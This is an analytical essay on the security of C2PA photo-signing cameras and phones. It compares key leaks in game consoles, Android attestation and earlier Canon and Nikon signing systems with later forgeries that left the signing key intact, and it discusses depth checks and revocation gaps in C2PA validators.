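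The hardware also differs. None of the attacks in the table was on a camera or a phone, and a weakness in an Intel server is no evidence of the same weakness in an image sensor. The general pattern seems more likely to apply to cameras and phones. Attacks on secure elements, which do few things, have needed rare skills and fairly expensive equipment. Complicated processors that protect keys alongside many other jobs have had a worse record. This favours designs like the Pixel 10's, which keeps its keys in a separate chip, over those that rely on a trusted execution environment alone.

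The published record understates the risk to a camera in one respect. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated EUCLEAK as moderately severe and noted that an attacker would need physical possession of the token, knowledge of the victim's accounts and specialised equipment. Roche adds that a thief would have to put the opened token back together and return it before the victim noticed. These are serious obstacles for a thief, but a forger who owns the camera doesn't have to steal anything, hide the damage or hurry, and can practise on a second camera of the same model. The forger needs only the skill and the money for the equipment. Games consoles are a closer comparison, because their makers also sell locked hardware to the people who most want to open it.

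## What happened to keys in consoles, phones and earlier signing cameras

Console makers have sold locked hardware to uncooperative customers for decades. A console is supposed to run only software its maker has approved, because an owner who can run anything can also run pirated games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a talk by Tony Chen of Microsoft, likens the task to building a nuclear shelter in hostile territory while still letting anyone with the right key enter easily.

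Consoles are a fairer sample than the security chips that researchers have broken, because hackers have tried to open nearly all of them. Every console since the first Atari was more or less designed to prevent piracy, and before the Xbox One's generation people had modified every one to allow it, according to Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. At a hacker conference in Berlin, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, listed how long some of these machines had lasted. The Wii took one month, the PSP two, the original Xbox four, the Nintendo DS six, the GameCube and the Xbox 360 twelve each, and the PlayStation 3 four years. The median is six months. (In this list, a hacked console is one that runs unapproved software, which doesn't always require a stolen key.)

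### One secret in every Xbox

Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in November 2001. When switched on, it ran a tiny start-up program hidden inside one of its chips. That program decrypted and checked the next one, which checked the next, and so on up to the game. The whole chain depended on a 128-bit key in the first program, and every Xbox contained the same key.

In May 2002 Huang, a graduate student at MIT, explained in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* how he had obtained the secret key from Microsoft's console. Microsoft had put a decoy start-up program where people would look first, and it confused him for a while. Opening the chip would have been slow and expensive, so he instead read the key as it passed between two chips inside the console. Microsoft had left that connection unencrypted and relied on its speed for protection. Commercial equipment for reading it cost more than $25,000,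 but Huang built his own in three weeks of spare time for about $50 a circuit board.

The Xbox used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who had it could prepare software that any Xbox would accept. As The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* put it, "if you've got one, you've got them all". Microsoft couldn't change the key in consoles it had already sold, because the key was part of the chip.

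Huang concluded that a company that ships secrets in its hardware should assume that users "will eventually–and perhaps quickly–know your secrets". He recommended using digital signatures. Microsoft would keep the private key to itself, and the console would contain only the public key, which a thief couldn't use to forge signatures.

Camera makers can't adopt this remedy, because a camera has to make signatures and not only check them.

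### Sony's repeated number

The PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, used the arrangement Huang had recommended, in which Sony kept the private key and the console needed only the public one. In December 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow, whose members included bushing and marcan, announced that it had calculated Sony's private key without access to it.

BBC's *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* explains the mistake. Sony signed its software with ECDSA, the method that also appears in the attacks on TPMs and the YubiKey, but its signing software used the same secret number *k* each time instead of a fresh one. Recall the equation

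*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

in which *d* is the private key. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which is not enough to solve it. Two signatures made with the same *k* give two equations with the same two unknowns, and ordinary algebra then reveals both.

Fail0verflow published its method but not the keys. Within days George Hotz, an American hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, obtained the console's master key with a similar technique and put it online.

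This was Sony's own key, not a single console's, so its loss affected every PlayStation 3. A member of fail0verflow told the BBC that only new hardware could fix the problem. Game Informer (2011) reported that Sony promised to fix it "through network updates". Both were partly right. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sony PS3 hacked again*, firmware version 3.60 closed most of the known holes. Owners who wanted to keep running their own software had to stay on older firmware and give up Sony's online network.

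Another group later published a further key, which made Sony's future updates much easier to decrypt. The group had apparently held it for some time and released it only because others planned to make money from it. Sony had no reason to replace a key it didn't know others had, and a camera maker would be in the same position.

Sony also sued Hotz and fail0verflow in January 2011. By the end of March, almost three months after the key became public, Hotz had agreed to a permanent ban on distributing hacking tools for Sony's products, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Sony's Antipiracy Approach Made It a Hacker Target* recounts.

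The PlayStation 3 may have lasted four years partly because Sony originally let owners install Linux, a free operating system, which gave hackers less reason to attack it. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, an earlier article with a similar list of devices, found that better security systems took longer to break, but it also recorded that people had attacked the devices mostly to run Linux or "homebrew", software written by hobbyists. Piracy followed as a side effect.

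Sony left Linux out of a new model and then, in 2010, removed it from older consoles after Hotz announced an earlier attack. The fail0verflow member told the BBC that removing Linux made the console "a valid target". Hackers broke the console only twelve months after Sony closed it, by the count of bushing and colleagues. They had an interest in presenting people like themselves as hobbyists rather than pirates, but the dates fit their explanation.

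### A flaw that Nintendo couldn't update

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017. Thirteen months later, Kate Temkin of the group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of its Nvidia processor. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) noted that an attacker would need physical access to the console, which its owner already has. All of the roughly 15 million Switches Nintendo had shipped had the flaw, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*.

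Everything else in a machine depends on its start-up code being trustworthy, so chip makers often put that code in memory that nobody can rewrite. This stops attackers from changing the code, but it also stops the maker from fixing flaws. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) explains that Nvidia could make small changes to the Switch's start-up code in the factory but none after that. Nintendo later sold corrected consoles, but the earlier ones stayed vulnerable. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, uses the Switch as its example of a known weakness of this kind.

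The Register reported that another group besides ReSwitched was already developing its own software for the Switch, based on the same flaw or a very similar one.

The Switch case also shows a limit of giving each device its own key. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reports that, according to Temkin, the flaw could expose secrets stored in each chip's fuses. If every chip has a different secret, an attacker has to attack each console separately, but the same method will work on all of them because they share the flaw.

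### What leaked from the PlayStation 5

People in the hacking scene began discussing a leak of the PlayStation 5's start-up keys late on 31 December 2025, five years after the console went on sale. International Business Times' *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* gives that date, but its headline goes further than its text, which says practical attacks "may not arrive overnight".

Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* is more careful, describing the keys as "allegedly" leaked. They would let people try to decrypt and study the console's start-up software, but attackers would still have to find a way to make the console run unapproved programs. If the keys are genuine, Sony can replace them only in chips it hasn't made yet. TechSpot gives a similar account, but both outlets draw on a report by the website The CyberSec Guru, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

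### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Microsoft secured the Xbox One much better than its first console. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, as Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* notes, and nobody publicly broke its hardware protection until 2026. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* quotes Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, calling the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced".

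Markus Gaasedelen, the researcher who finally broke the Xbox One's security, describes its design in the abstract of his talk, reproduced in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Microsoft protected each layer of the software separately and tied it to keys that change over time, so someone who broke one version could not use that success to decrypt or run later ones. Microsoft could therefore replace a broken layer, much as Intel can renew attestation keys after fixing a flaw.

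The start-up code in the processor was the only part Microsoft could not replace. Microsoft kept that code small and simple, and hardened it against attack. Gaasedelen bypassed it using fault injection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* calls this the first successful attack on the console's start-up code.

According to OpenCritic, the Xbox One hack lets people run unapproved code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. No update can correct it. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use.

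Commenters on Hacker News tend to think the Xbox One lasted because nobody cared enough to break it, rather than because its design was so good. They point out that its games were also available on PCs, and that Microsoft offered an official developer mode in which owners could run homebrew. The PlayStation 3 also lasted longer while it allowed Linux, so lack of motive probably played some part.

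Low interest can't be the whole explanation, though. TweakTown mentions numerous failed attempts over the years, and the successful attack had to go through the one part that Microsoft could not make replaceable. The first Xbox lasted months before it was broken and the Xbox One lasted twelve years, although owners had physical possession of both. A camera maker that copied the Xbox One's approach could reasonably hope for years of protection, but not permanent protection.

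### Android's shared attestation keys

Some phone owners attack their own devices because they want to replace the operating system and still use banking or video apps that won't run on modified phones. These apps rely on attestation, and a leaked attestation key can make a device appear to be a genuine, unmodified phone.

Manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch attestation key" from Google in each phone at the factory (Google, 2019). Many phones shared each key, which helps protect privacy because a signature from a key that thousands of phones use doesn't reveal which phone made it. But one leak compromises the whole batch. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* points out that if Google revokes the key, many honest owners' phones fail the check too.

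Such keys have leaked repeatedly. A-SIT Plus reports that Google's public revocation list contains the serial numbers of many certificates whose private keys leaked. Guardsquare (2026), a company that sells protection for mobile apps, describes people sharing leaked keys in forums and chat groups. These people keep changing where they share the keys and which file formats they use, so that it takes longer for someone to notice a leaked key and revoke it. A person who used a leaked key privately and never shared it would be even harder to catch.

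Google has changed the system twice in response to such risks. In 2019 it announced a replacement for its original revocation system, which it had found too inflexible. Its bigger change was Remote Key Provisioning, which now supplies the Pixel 10's certificates. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that the factory now records only the phone's public key, and Google later sends the phone short-lived certificates over the network. Manufacturers therefore no longer have a stock of private keys to lose. A phone with compromised keys can also recover without a repair by the manufacturer, which was previously necessary.

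### Canon and Nikon before C2PA

Canon and Nikon were selling cameras that signed their photographs long before C2PA existed, and the Russian company ElcomSoft broke both systems. ElcomSoft sells forensic and password-recovery software, so it stood to gain from the publicity, but it published forged pictures that anyone with the makers' verification products could test.

Canon's system added Original Decision Data to each picture. Customers could check the data with a kit that included special software and a smart card. The last version of the kit cost about $700. The Associated Press used the system, according to Computerworld, and Canon also promoted it for legal evidence.

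ElcomSoft announced on 30 November 2010, in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised*, that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) reported that the company's forgeries included images of astronauts planting a Soviet flag on the moon and the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle. Canon's verification kit accepted the forgeries as unaltered originals. Computerworld lists ten models, from the EOS 20D to the EOS 7D, whose keys ElcomSoft's analyst Dmitry Sklyarov had obtained.

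In the older version of the system, every camera of the same model had the same key. In 1993, Friedman had proposed giving each camera its own key to avoid this. Canon adopted separate keys in a newer version, introduced in 2007. But Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, showed that the key from one camera was enough to forge pictures that appeared to come from any other camera using that version. The check apparently did not tie each key firmly enough to the camera named in the file.

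Canon's method had another weakness in principle because it used message authentication codes. The checking kit held secrets that could also be used to make forgeries, so Canon had to protect it as carefully as the cameras. Nikon avoided this by using digital signatures, which its software could check with only a public key.

That did not save Nikon, because its cameras handled the private key carelessly. On 28 April 2011 Katalov (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System*, announced that ElcomSoft had extracted the key from a Nikon camera and signed a set of altered pictures, which Nikon's software accepted. Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, wrote that the loss invalidated signatures from all nine current models with the feature, including the D3X, the D700 and the D200. A single key could only have done so much harm if those models shared it. (The flaw that led Nikon to suspend its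 C2PA service in 2025, found on the Z6III, was of a different kind and did not require the key.)

### How the camera makers responded

Sklyarov reported the flaw to Canon on 21 September 2010. ElcomSoft told Computerworld that a senior manager in Canon's technical department eventually acknowledged receiving the report, but Sklyarov wrote in slides from the following spring that there was still no response.

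In an undated notice, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, Canon warned customers that its three checking products could wrongly verify retouched pictures as authentic. Canon offered no repair in the notice and referred customers with questions to the support centre.

Canon's system had a Common Criteria certificate, at one of the scheme's lower levels. Japan's certification body issued it on 30 August 2007 and revoked it on 1 July 2011, according to IPA's *EOS Original Data Security System* (2007). The certificate remained in force for seven months after ElcomSoft published its forgeries.

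Nikon did less. Katalov says ElcomSoft contacted Nikon's American, European and Japanese offices and received only a standard reply telling it to ask the dealer who had sold the product. To repair the system, Nikon would have had to redesign how its cameras stored the key, create a new key, and update its checking software to reject the old one. It would also have had to admit that signatures from its existing cameras were unreliable. The photography website Imaging Resource (2011) had no news of a fix from either company for existing cameras.

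Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for the cameras it had already sold. For future models he recommended a separate security chip that never releases its key, which is roughly what the Pixel 10 has. He also recommended blocking non-Canon software from running on the camera, so that it couldn't misuse the key.

In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-writing a paper fifteen years earlier on the loss of a camera's key. That paper proposed a hash chain, a sequence in which each value depends on the one before, to limit what a thief could do with a stolen key.

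### Shared secrets, and what they are worth

A shared key is more likely to leak than a separate one, because any one of its holders can expose it. Suppose 100,000 cameras share a key, and the owner of each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of extracting and publishing it. (Both figures are invented.) The probability that the key stays secret is

(1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14.

If all 100,000 cameras share one key, there is an 86% chance that it gets out, which puts every camera under suspicion. If each camera has its own key, the same owners will expose about two keys on average, and the other cameras are unaffected. But they are unaffected only if the checking software ties each key to its own camera, which Canon's apparently failed to do.

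| Product | Launch to public break | What the units shared | Repair of units already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 4 to 6 months | Start-up key | None possible |
| PlayStation 3 | 4 years | Sony's signing key | Partial, by updates |
| Switch | 13 months | Flaw in start-up code | None possible |
| PlayStation 5 (reported leak) | 5 years | Start-up keys | None possible |
| Xbox One, original version | 12 years | Flaw in start-up code | None possible |
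| Canon, older version | Nearly 7 years | One key per model | None possible |
| Canon, newer version | Nearly 4 years | Separate keys, but one could forge for all | None possible |
| Nikon | About 6 years after the oldest affected models | Signing key | None announced |

Canon's older system stayed unbroken for longer than the PlayStation 3, although it kept its keys in the camera's ordinary memory and had none of the console's elaborate protection. This is probably because few people tried to break it. Hardly anyone needed a forged Original Decision Data record, while millions of console owners wanted free games or to run their own software.

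A forger also needs less from an attack than a pirate does. A piracy method has to be cheap and simple enough for thousands of owners to use at home. The 2026 attack on the Xbox One is not very useful to pirates by that standard. Piracy methods also usually become public as they spread, whereas a forger needs only one device that signs false pictures and can keep the method private.

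## Can a photograph be forged without extracting the key?

In the two best-documented forgeries on C2PA cameras, the signing key never left the device. In September 2025, a photographer got a Nikon Z6III to sign pictures it had not taken, and in August 2026, Buchanan produced AI-made media with valid credentials from Google's Pixel Camera app. A forger can also photograph a screen, and may be able to insert false data between the image sensor and the processor.

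### Nikon's multiple exposures

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6III with firmware version 2.00 on 27 August 2025, saying it wanted to protect people and businesses in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. Owners had to apply through the Nikon Imaging Cloud service and load a certificate onto the camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* pointed out that the function was officially in beta. Any owner could still use it.

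About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and one of them can be a raw file already on the memory card. zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* traces the flaw to the camera's failure to check whether that file was authentic. The camera signed the blended result as its own photograph, wherever the contents had come from.

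Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had put a certificate on only one of them. He got that camera to sign a picture from the other one, showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!", and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online validator accepted it. In his account, published in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack stressed that he had bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, and he called the multiple-exposure feature a "soft target".

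Horshack also predicted that the camera would sign an AI-generated picture, and later that month he got it to sign one of a pug flying an airliner. The validator accepted that too. This was more serious than photographing a screen, because the signed file held a direct digital copy of the generated image, with no traces of a screen or lens. The pug had a purple tint, which Horshack explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* was there because he hadn't finished the colour conversion in his own software.

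The AI picture took more effort than the first one, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Horshack still did it without a laboratory, using consumer cameras that then sold for $2,697 each and software he had written himself.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after releasing the firmware. Its earlier signing system had lasted about six years before ElcomSoft announced that it had the key. This time, better protection for the key would not have stopped the camera from signing the pug image. Attestation would not have stopped it either, because it would have accurately reported that the camera was running Nikon's own unmodified firmware.

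According to zsystemuser, most people wouldn't attempt anything so convoluted, but content authentication has to be "100% secure from edge cases". That standard is too strict, since a signature that stops most forgers can still be useful evidence. But a skilled hobbyist with two cameras could exploit this edge case, and a camera maker should make forgery much harder than that.

### Nikon's response

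Nikon suspended its authenticity service and promised an update once it had corrected the problem. The suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that a camera with a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which would remove the certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing by staying offline, while an honest owner would probably lose the ability to sign.

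Nikon also revoked the certificates it had issued, yet checking sites went on accepting the forged pictures, as heise online's *Photo news* observed.

The flaw looks fairly easy to fix. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse to use unsigned files in a multiple exposure. Horshack suggested a simpler fix, that the camera not sign multiple exposures at all. Few photojournalists would miss the feature, since blended exposures have little place in news photography. Nikon could also sign the result but state in the manifest that part of it came from an unsigned file.

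Corrected firmware would not fix cameras whose owners kept the old version. PetaPixel hoped Nikon could use its online service to block signing on any camera without the corrected version. Google can similarly use attestation to reject Pixel phones that lack recent patches.

Nearly a year later, the service was still off, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware version 2.01 on 14 October 2026, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include fixes to exposure and autofocus and nothing about signing or multiple exposures. It is hard to explain a delay of more than a year by the multiple-exposure feature alone. Nikon may have found other ways to forge signed photographs that it needed to block, or it may have decided that the service wasn't worth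 the trouble.

### The Pixel forgery

The Pixel is a harder target. A journalist at Android Authority tried to fake a Pixel 10's credentials to make an AI-edited picture look as if it had come straight from the camera, but the "basic attempts were all failures". So Google's protection seems to stop a curious person with no special skills.

On 25 August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose valid credentials described it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted an AI-made video that YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera". YouTube reserves that label for videos whose C2PA credentials show that a camera recorded them and that nobody edited the sound or picture.

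Attestation shows how the phone started and which update it is running, but not whether someone has taken control since. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over the genuine operating system while it is running, every statement in the attestation is still true, even though Google's software no longer controls the phone.

Google therefore issues certificates to the compromised phone as usual, and the attacker poses as the camera app to request a signature from the security chip. The chip receives only a hash, so it can't distinguish this request from one made by the real app.

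Buchanan first made his forgeries with a hardware attack that required having the phone in hand but, by his account, only cheap equipment. By the time he published, he no longer needed that attack, because somebody had released software that gave an owner full control of fully updated Pixels. This made forgery possible for people without his skills. He reports testing the software method on a Pixel 8a and a Pixel 9a, both older than the Pixel 10. He also writes that such flaws in Android are now appearing faster than Google can ship patches, partly because of large language models.

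### What Google has done about it

Google removed the label from Buchanan's video on the day he published. He assumed somebody had done this by hand, and linked to another forged video in its place. Google can't solve the problem by removing labels one at a time, because it first has to know that a video is forged, and it knew about this one because Buchanan had announced it.

Buchanan says the parties concerned had known about the weaknesses for at least 90 days. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have responded publicly by early December 2026, apart from the removal of the label.

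Prompt patching would stop forgers who rely on published software flaws, but not those who know of an undisclosed flaw or have a working hardware attack.

A more thorough remedy would move the decision to sign from the operating system to a protected area of the hardware, much as Young and colleagues recommend for offline devices. An attacker who controlled the rest of the phone could no longer request a signature on any hash they liked. But the protected area would still have to receive the picture from another component, and an attacker who controlled that component could supply a forged one.

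### False data before the signature

Suppose the sensor produces readings *r*, and the camera turns them into a finished picture *P*(*r*). Leaving out the other parts of the manifest, a camera that signs at the end computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*P*(*r*))).

If a forger replaces the readings with false ones, *r′*, the camera computes

*s′* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*P*(*r′*))).

Both signatures pass the check. The signature *s′* is valid even if the secret key is safe and the processing software has not been tampered with, because the calculation does not depend on whether light from a scene produced *r′*. A forger who controls the software can also skip *P* and submit a finished picture.

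Apple bases its case for signing in the sensor on this gap. It requires what it calls "semantic authenticity": the finished image must faithfully show what the sensor captured, and the public must be able to verify the processing in between. A signature on the finished file can't by itself establish that the image is faithful, because it covers only what reached the signing step.

Apple was promoting an alternative when it made this argument, but the Nikon and Pixel forgeries support it well. In both cases, a picture entered the process after the sensor, and the device signed it anyway. PetaPixel's suggested fix for the Z6III applies Apple's principle on a small scale, since the camera would accept only pictures it could trace to an authenticated capture.

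Horshack went through a menu option and Buchanan through the operating system. But neither fed false data through the connection between the sensor and the processor, the part of the path that Apple and *Signing Right Away* focus on most. Tampering with that connection requires working inside the camera, and a forger has little reason to do that while easier methods work. If camera makers block those methods, forgers will have more reason to attack the connection.

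### Photographing a screen

Even a sensor that signs its readings as soon as it makes them will sign a photograph of a screen, because light from the screen did reach the sensor. Vilesov and colleagues define a real image as one in which camera hardware captures a real-world scene. A signature can verify only the hardware part of that definition, so their photograph of an AI-generated image, taken with a C2PA app in 2024, passed verification.

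YouTube acknowledges the same risk for its "Captured with a camera" label and calls it "air-gapping". It expects camera makers to keep developing ways to detect the trick, but warns that detection may vary in quality for now.

Recapture is the cheapest route. The forger needs a good screen and a signing camera, and finding a method takes almost no effort. The hard part is making the result look right. A screen's pixel grid can interact with the sensor's grid to produce wavy bands called moiré, and existing software for detecting recaptured pictures usually checks for them. Vilesov and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A single photograph flattens a three-dimensional scene into two dimensions, so a wide street far away and a small picture of it close up can look almost identical.

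In 1993, Friedman proposed recording the lens's focusing distance, an early attempt to detect photographs taken of other pictures. A photograph that appeared to show a street would look suspicious if the lens had been focused at 40 centimetres.

### Sony's depth check

Sony has gone further by recording depth across the picture. It tells professional customers that "a digital signature alone cannot confirm authenticity". Some of its cameras don't support the depth check.

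The depth data comes from the autofocus system, as Digital Camera World explains. A common type of autofocus compares the light that arrives through opposite sides of the lens. The two views line up for anything in focus and drift apart for anything nearer or farther away. If the lens is focused at distance *Z*₀, the shift for a point at distance *Z* is roughly proportional to

|1/*Z*₀ − 1/*Z*|.

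When a screen squarely faces the camera, all of it is at the same distance, so the shift is about the same everywhere on it, whatever picture it shows. If the screen is tilted, the shift changes smoothly across it. In a real scene, the shift jumps at the edges of objects.

If the photojournalist focuses on a rescuer 2 metres away and a wall behind is 4 metres from the camera, the difference is 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25. If the photojournalist focuses on a boat 50 metres away, with a house at 100 metres, the difference is 1/50 − 1/100 = 0.01, or 25 times smaller. This kind of system can therefore measure a real distant view as nearly flat. Sony's method may be more refined than this simple geometry, but the geometry helps explain why the check is sometimes inconclusive.

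Sony has also announced a version for video, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025). Video should make the task easier. Vilesov and colleagues note that even slight shaking of a hand-held camera can reveal depth, because near objects move across the frame more than distant ones.

### How far a depth check can go

A forger can respond to a depth check with a better display. Vilesov and colleagues point out that a camera with two lenses can work out depth by comparing their views, but a display like a virtual reality headset could show each lens a different picture. They also describe experimental displays that place parts of an image at several focal distances, which could defeat methods that judge depth from focus. They were discussing methods in general and did not test Sony's cameras. These displays would cost more than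 an ordinary television, so a depth check makes recapture more expensive even if it can't prevent it.

Their advice is to measure more properties of the light. Lasers can measure distance directly, for instance, and some sensors can detect polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. A forger would then have to imitate all of these at once. The camera maker has to pay for every extra sensor, though, so the researchers treat the choice as a trade-off. In simplified form, the maker should choose the set of measurements *θ* that maximises

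*A*(*θ*) − *βc*(*θ*),

where *A* is how well the camera can tell a real scene from an imitation, *c* is the cost of the sensors, and *β* is how much weight the maker gives to that cost. A camera for news agencies could justify a smaller *β* than a cheap phone.

A camera that refused to sign pictures of flat subjects would be useless for documenting evidence on paper. Vilesov and colleagues suggest that the credential should instead state whether the subject was flat or three-dimensional and leave the judgement to the viewer. It would be sensible for checking software to do the same, because a flat result should worry an editor if the picture shows a flood but not if it shows a letter.

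Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Sony's check, so outsiders don't know how many photographs of screens it catches or how many real scenes it fails to confirm. A useful test would include distant landscapes and large, high-quality displays, since an ordinary laptop screen at arm's length is the easy case.

Even a perfect depth check would have nothing to object to in a staged scene. Actors in a flooded car park are three-dimensional.

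### What an unbroken key is worth

| Forgery | Did the key leave the device? | Condition of the software | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon Z6III, 2025 | No | The maker's own, unmodified | Don't sign multiple exposures, or accept only authenticated files |
| Pixel Camera, 2026 | No | Genuine at start-up, compromised afterwards | Patches, and signing out of the operating system's reach |
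| Recapture with a C2PA app, 2024 | No | Working as designed | Depth checks and extra sensors |

A forger will normally take the cheapest route available, so the formula for the average cost of a forgery, *F*/*n* + *c*, needs a separate value for each route *i*. The one that counts is the smallest value of

*F*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ

among all the routes. The cost of extracting a key is one of these values, so it sets only an upper limit on the cost of a forgery. If a maker replaced a chip that costs €40,000 to break with one that costs €4 million, a forger who could use a menu option or a television would pay no more than before.

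This affects how much we can learn about cameras from the history of broken hardware. The record of attacks on TPMs and secure elements is mostly about extracting keys, and a camera could keep its key secret while signing false pictures. The record of games consoles is more relevant, because a console usually counts as broken once it runs software its maker hasn't approved. Buchanan did something close to that on the Pixel, about a year after Google announced signing on the Pixel 10.

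The key still has to stay secret, because anyone with a copy could sign a fake picture and fake depth data, bypassing the camera's other safeguards. Secrecy also forces a forger to keep a working device, and Google can refuse to certify a compromised Pixel if it identifies the phone.

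## Can revocation repair a break?

A forged photograph with a valid signature keeps passing verification until someone notices the forgery, the certificate authority revokes the right certificates, and the validators people use check for the revocation. The cameras affected have usually taken genuine photographs too, and revocation discredits those along with the forgeries unless there is a way to tell them apart.

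The formula for the average cost of a forgery, *F*/*n* + *c*, shows why speed matters. A forger who makes *r* pictures a day gets roughly

*n* = *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

uses out of a method. Here *t*₁ is the number of days until somebody notices, *t*₂ is the further delay until the authority revokes the certificates, and *t*₃ is the delay until validators start rejecting the forgeries. Nikon's case gives a rough figure for each.

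### Nikon's revocation

Nikon confirmed the Z6III's multiple-exposure flaw on 4 September 2025, eight days after releasing the firmware, so *t*₁ was about a week. It was that short partly by luck, because Horshack announced what he had found, whereas a fraudster would have kept it secret.

Suspending the service did not affect pictures that cameras had already signed. Horshack pointed out on Nikon Rumors that any forgeries among them would still pass verification, even after a firmware fix, unless Nikon revoked the certificates. Later in September, Nikon emailed registered owners to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras since the launch, and that the credentials on their photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

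Nikon had little choice but to discard genuine photographs. A revocation can exempt photographs taken before a flaw appeared, but this flaw arrived in the same firmware as the signing function, so there were no earlier signed photographs to exempt. The loss was small because Nikon had suspended the service within about nine days of launching it, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported. The same decision about a service that had run for five years would have caused a much greater loss.

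Revocation was also the only remedy for cameras that stayed offline and so kept their certificates. Nikon couldn't stop these cameras from signing, but it could make their signatures worthless if validators checked for revocation.

PetaPixel reported that C2PA's software kit included code for a revocation check, but that the available validators left it off by default. With the check turned on, Horshack's forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of one free validator to make the check standard, and said that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could".

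Nikon did control its own checking service and switched it off for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*. The column guessed that few fake photographs had resulted, since hardly anyone used the system yet. It also suggested that the companies behind Content Credentials check each other's new firmware for such gaps before release, which might have caught this one.

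More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues tested two validators from C2PA's list of conforming products on an AI image that Horshack's Z6III had signed. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. So *t*₃ was over six months for at least one major validator, many times longer than *t*₁ and *t*₂ together.

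Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked the certificates. In September 2025, PetaPixel reported that Nikon had already done so. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* said that Nikon would revoke them, and Golaszewski and colleagues give November 2025. September looks more likely, because Horshack's pictures already failed a forced check by then and the researchers' summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after any day in November.

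The service had not resumed by December 2026. Nikon has kept developing Imaging Cloud, the platform through which owners got their certificates, and announced in August that it would add five gigabytes of photo storage, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

### Why a validator may skip the check

The validators that accepted the forgery may have been following C2PA's rules. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, published in January (C2PA, 2026), handles revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Someone asks the authority about one certificate, and the authority returns a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown.

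Just before signing a photograph, a connected camera can ask the certificate authority whether its certificate has been revoked and store the response in the manifest. Other software can add a response later. If the manifest contains no usable response, the validator may query the authority directly, but C2PA makes this step optional to protect privacy.

A validator that doesn't check whether a certificate has been revoked has to record that it skipped the check. C2PA classes this record as information, not as a failure, so the file can still count as valid and even trusted. For revocation, the definition of a valid manifest requires only that the validator has not received a "revoked" response, so a validator that skips the check still meets the requirement. If a camera's certificate provides no way to check its status, the validator must treat it as not revoked.

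Stored answers have a different weakness, because an answer of "good" from the day of the photograph can't reflect a break discovered a year later. C2PA still lets a validator rely on a stored answer, together with a trusted timestamp, without checking again. This protects honest photographs from a later revocation, but it also protects forgeries made before anyone noticed the flaw.

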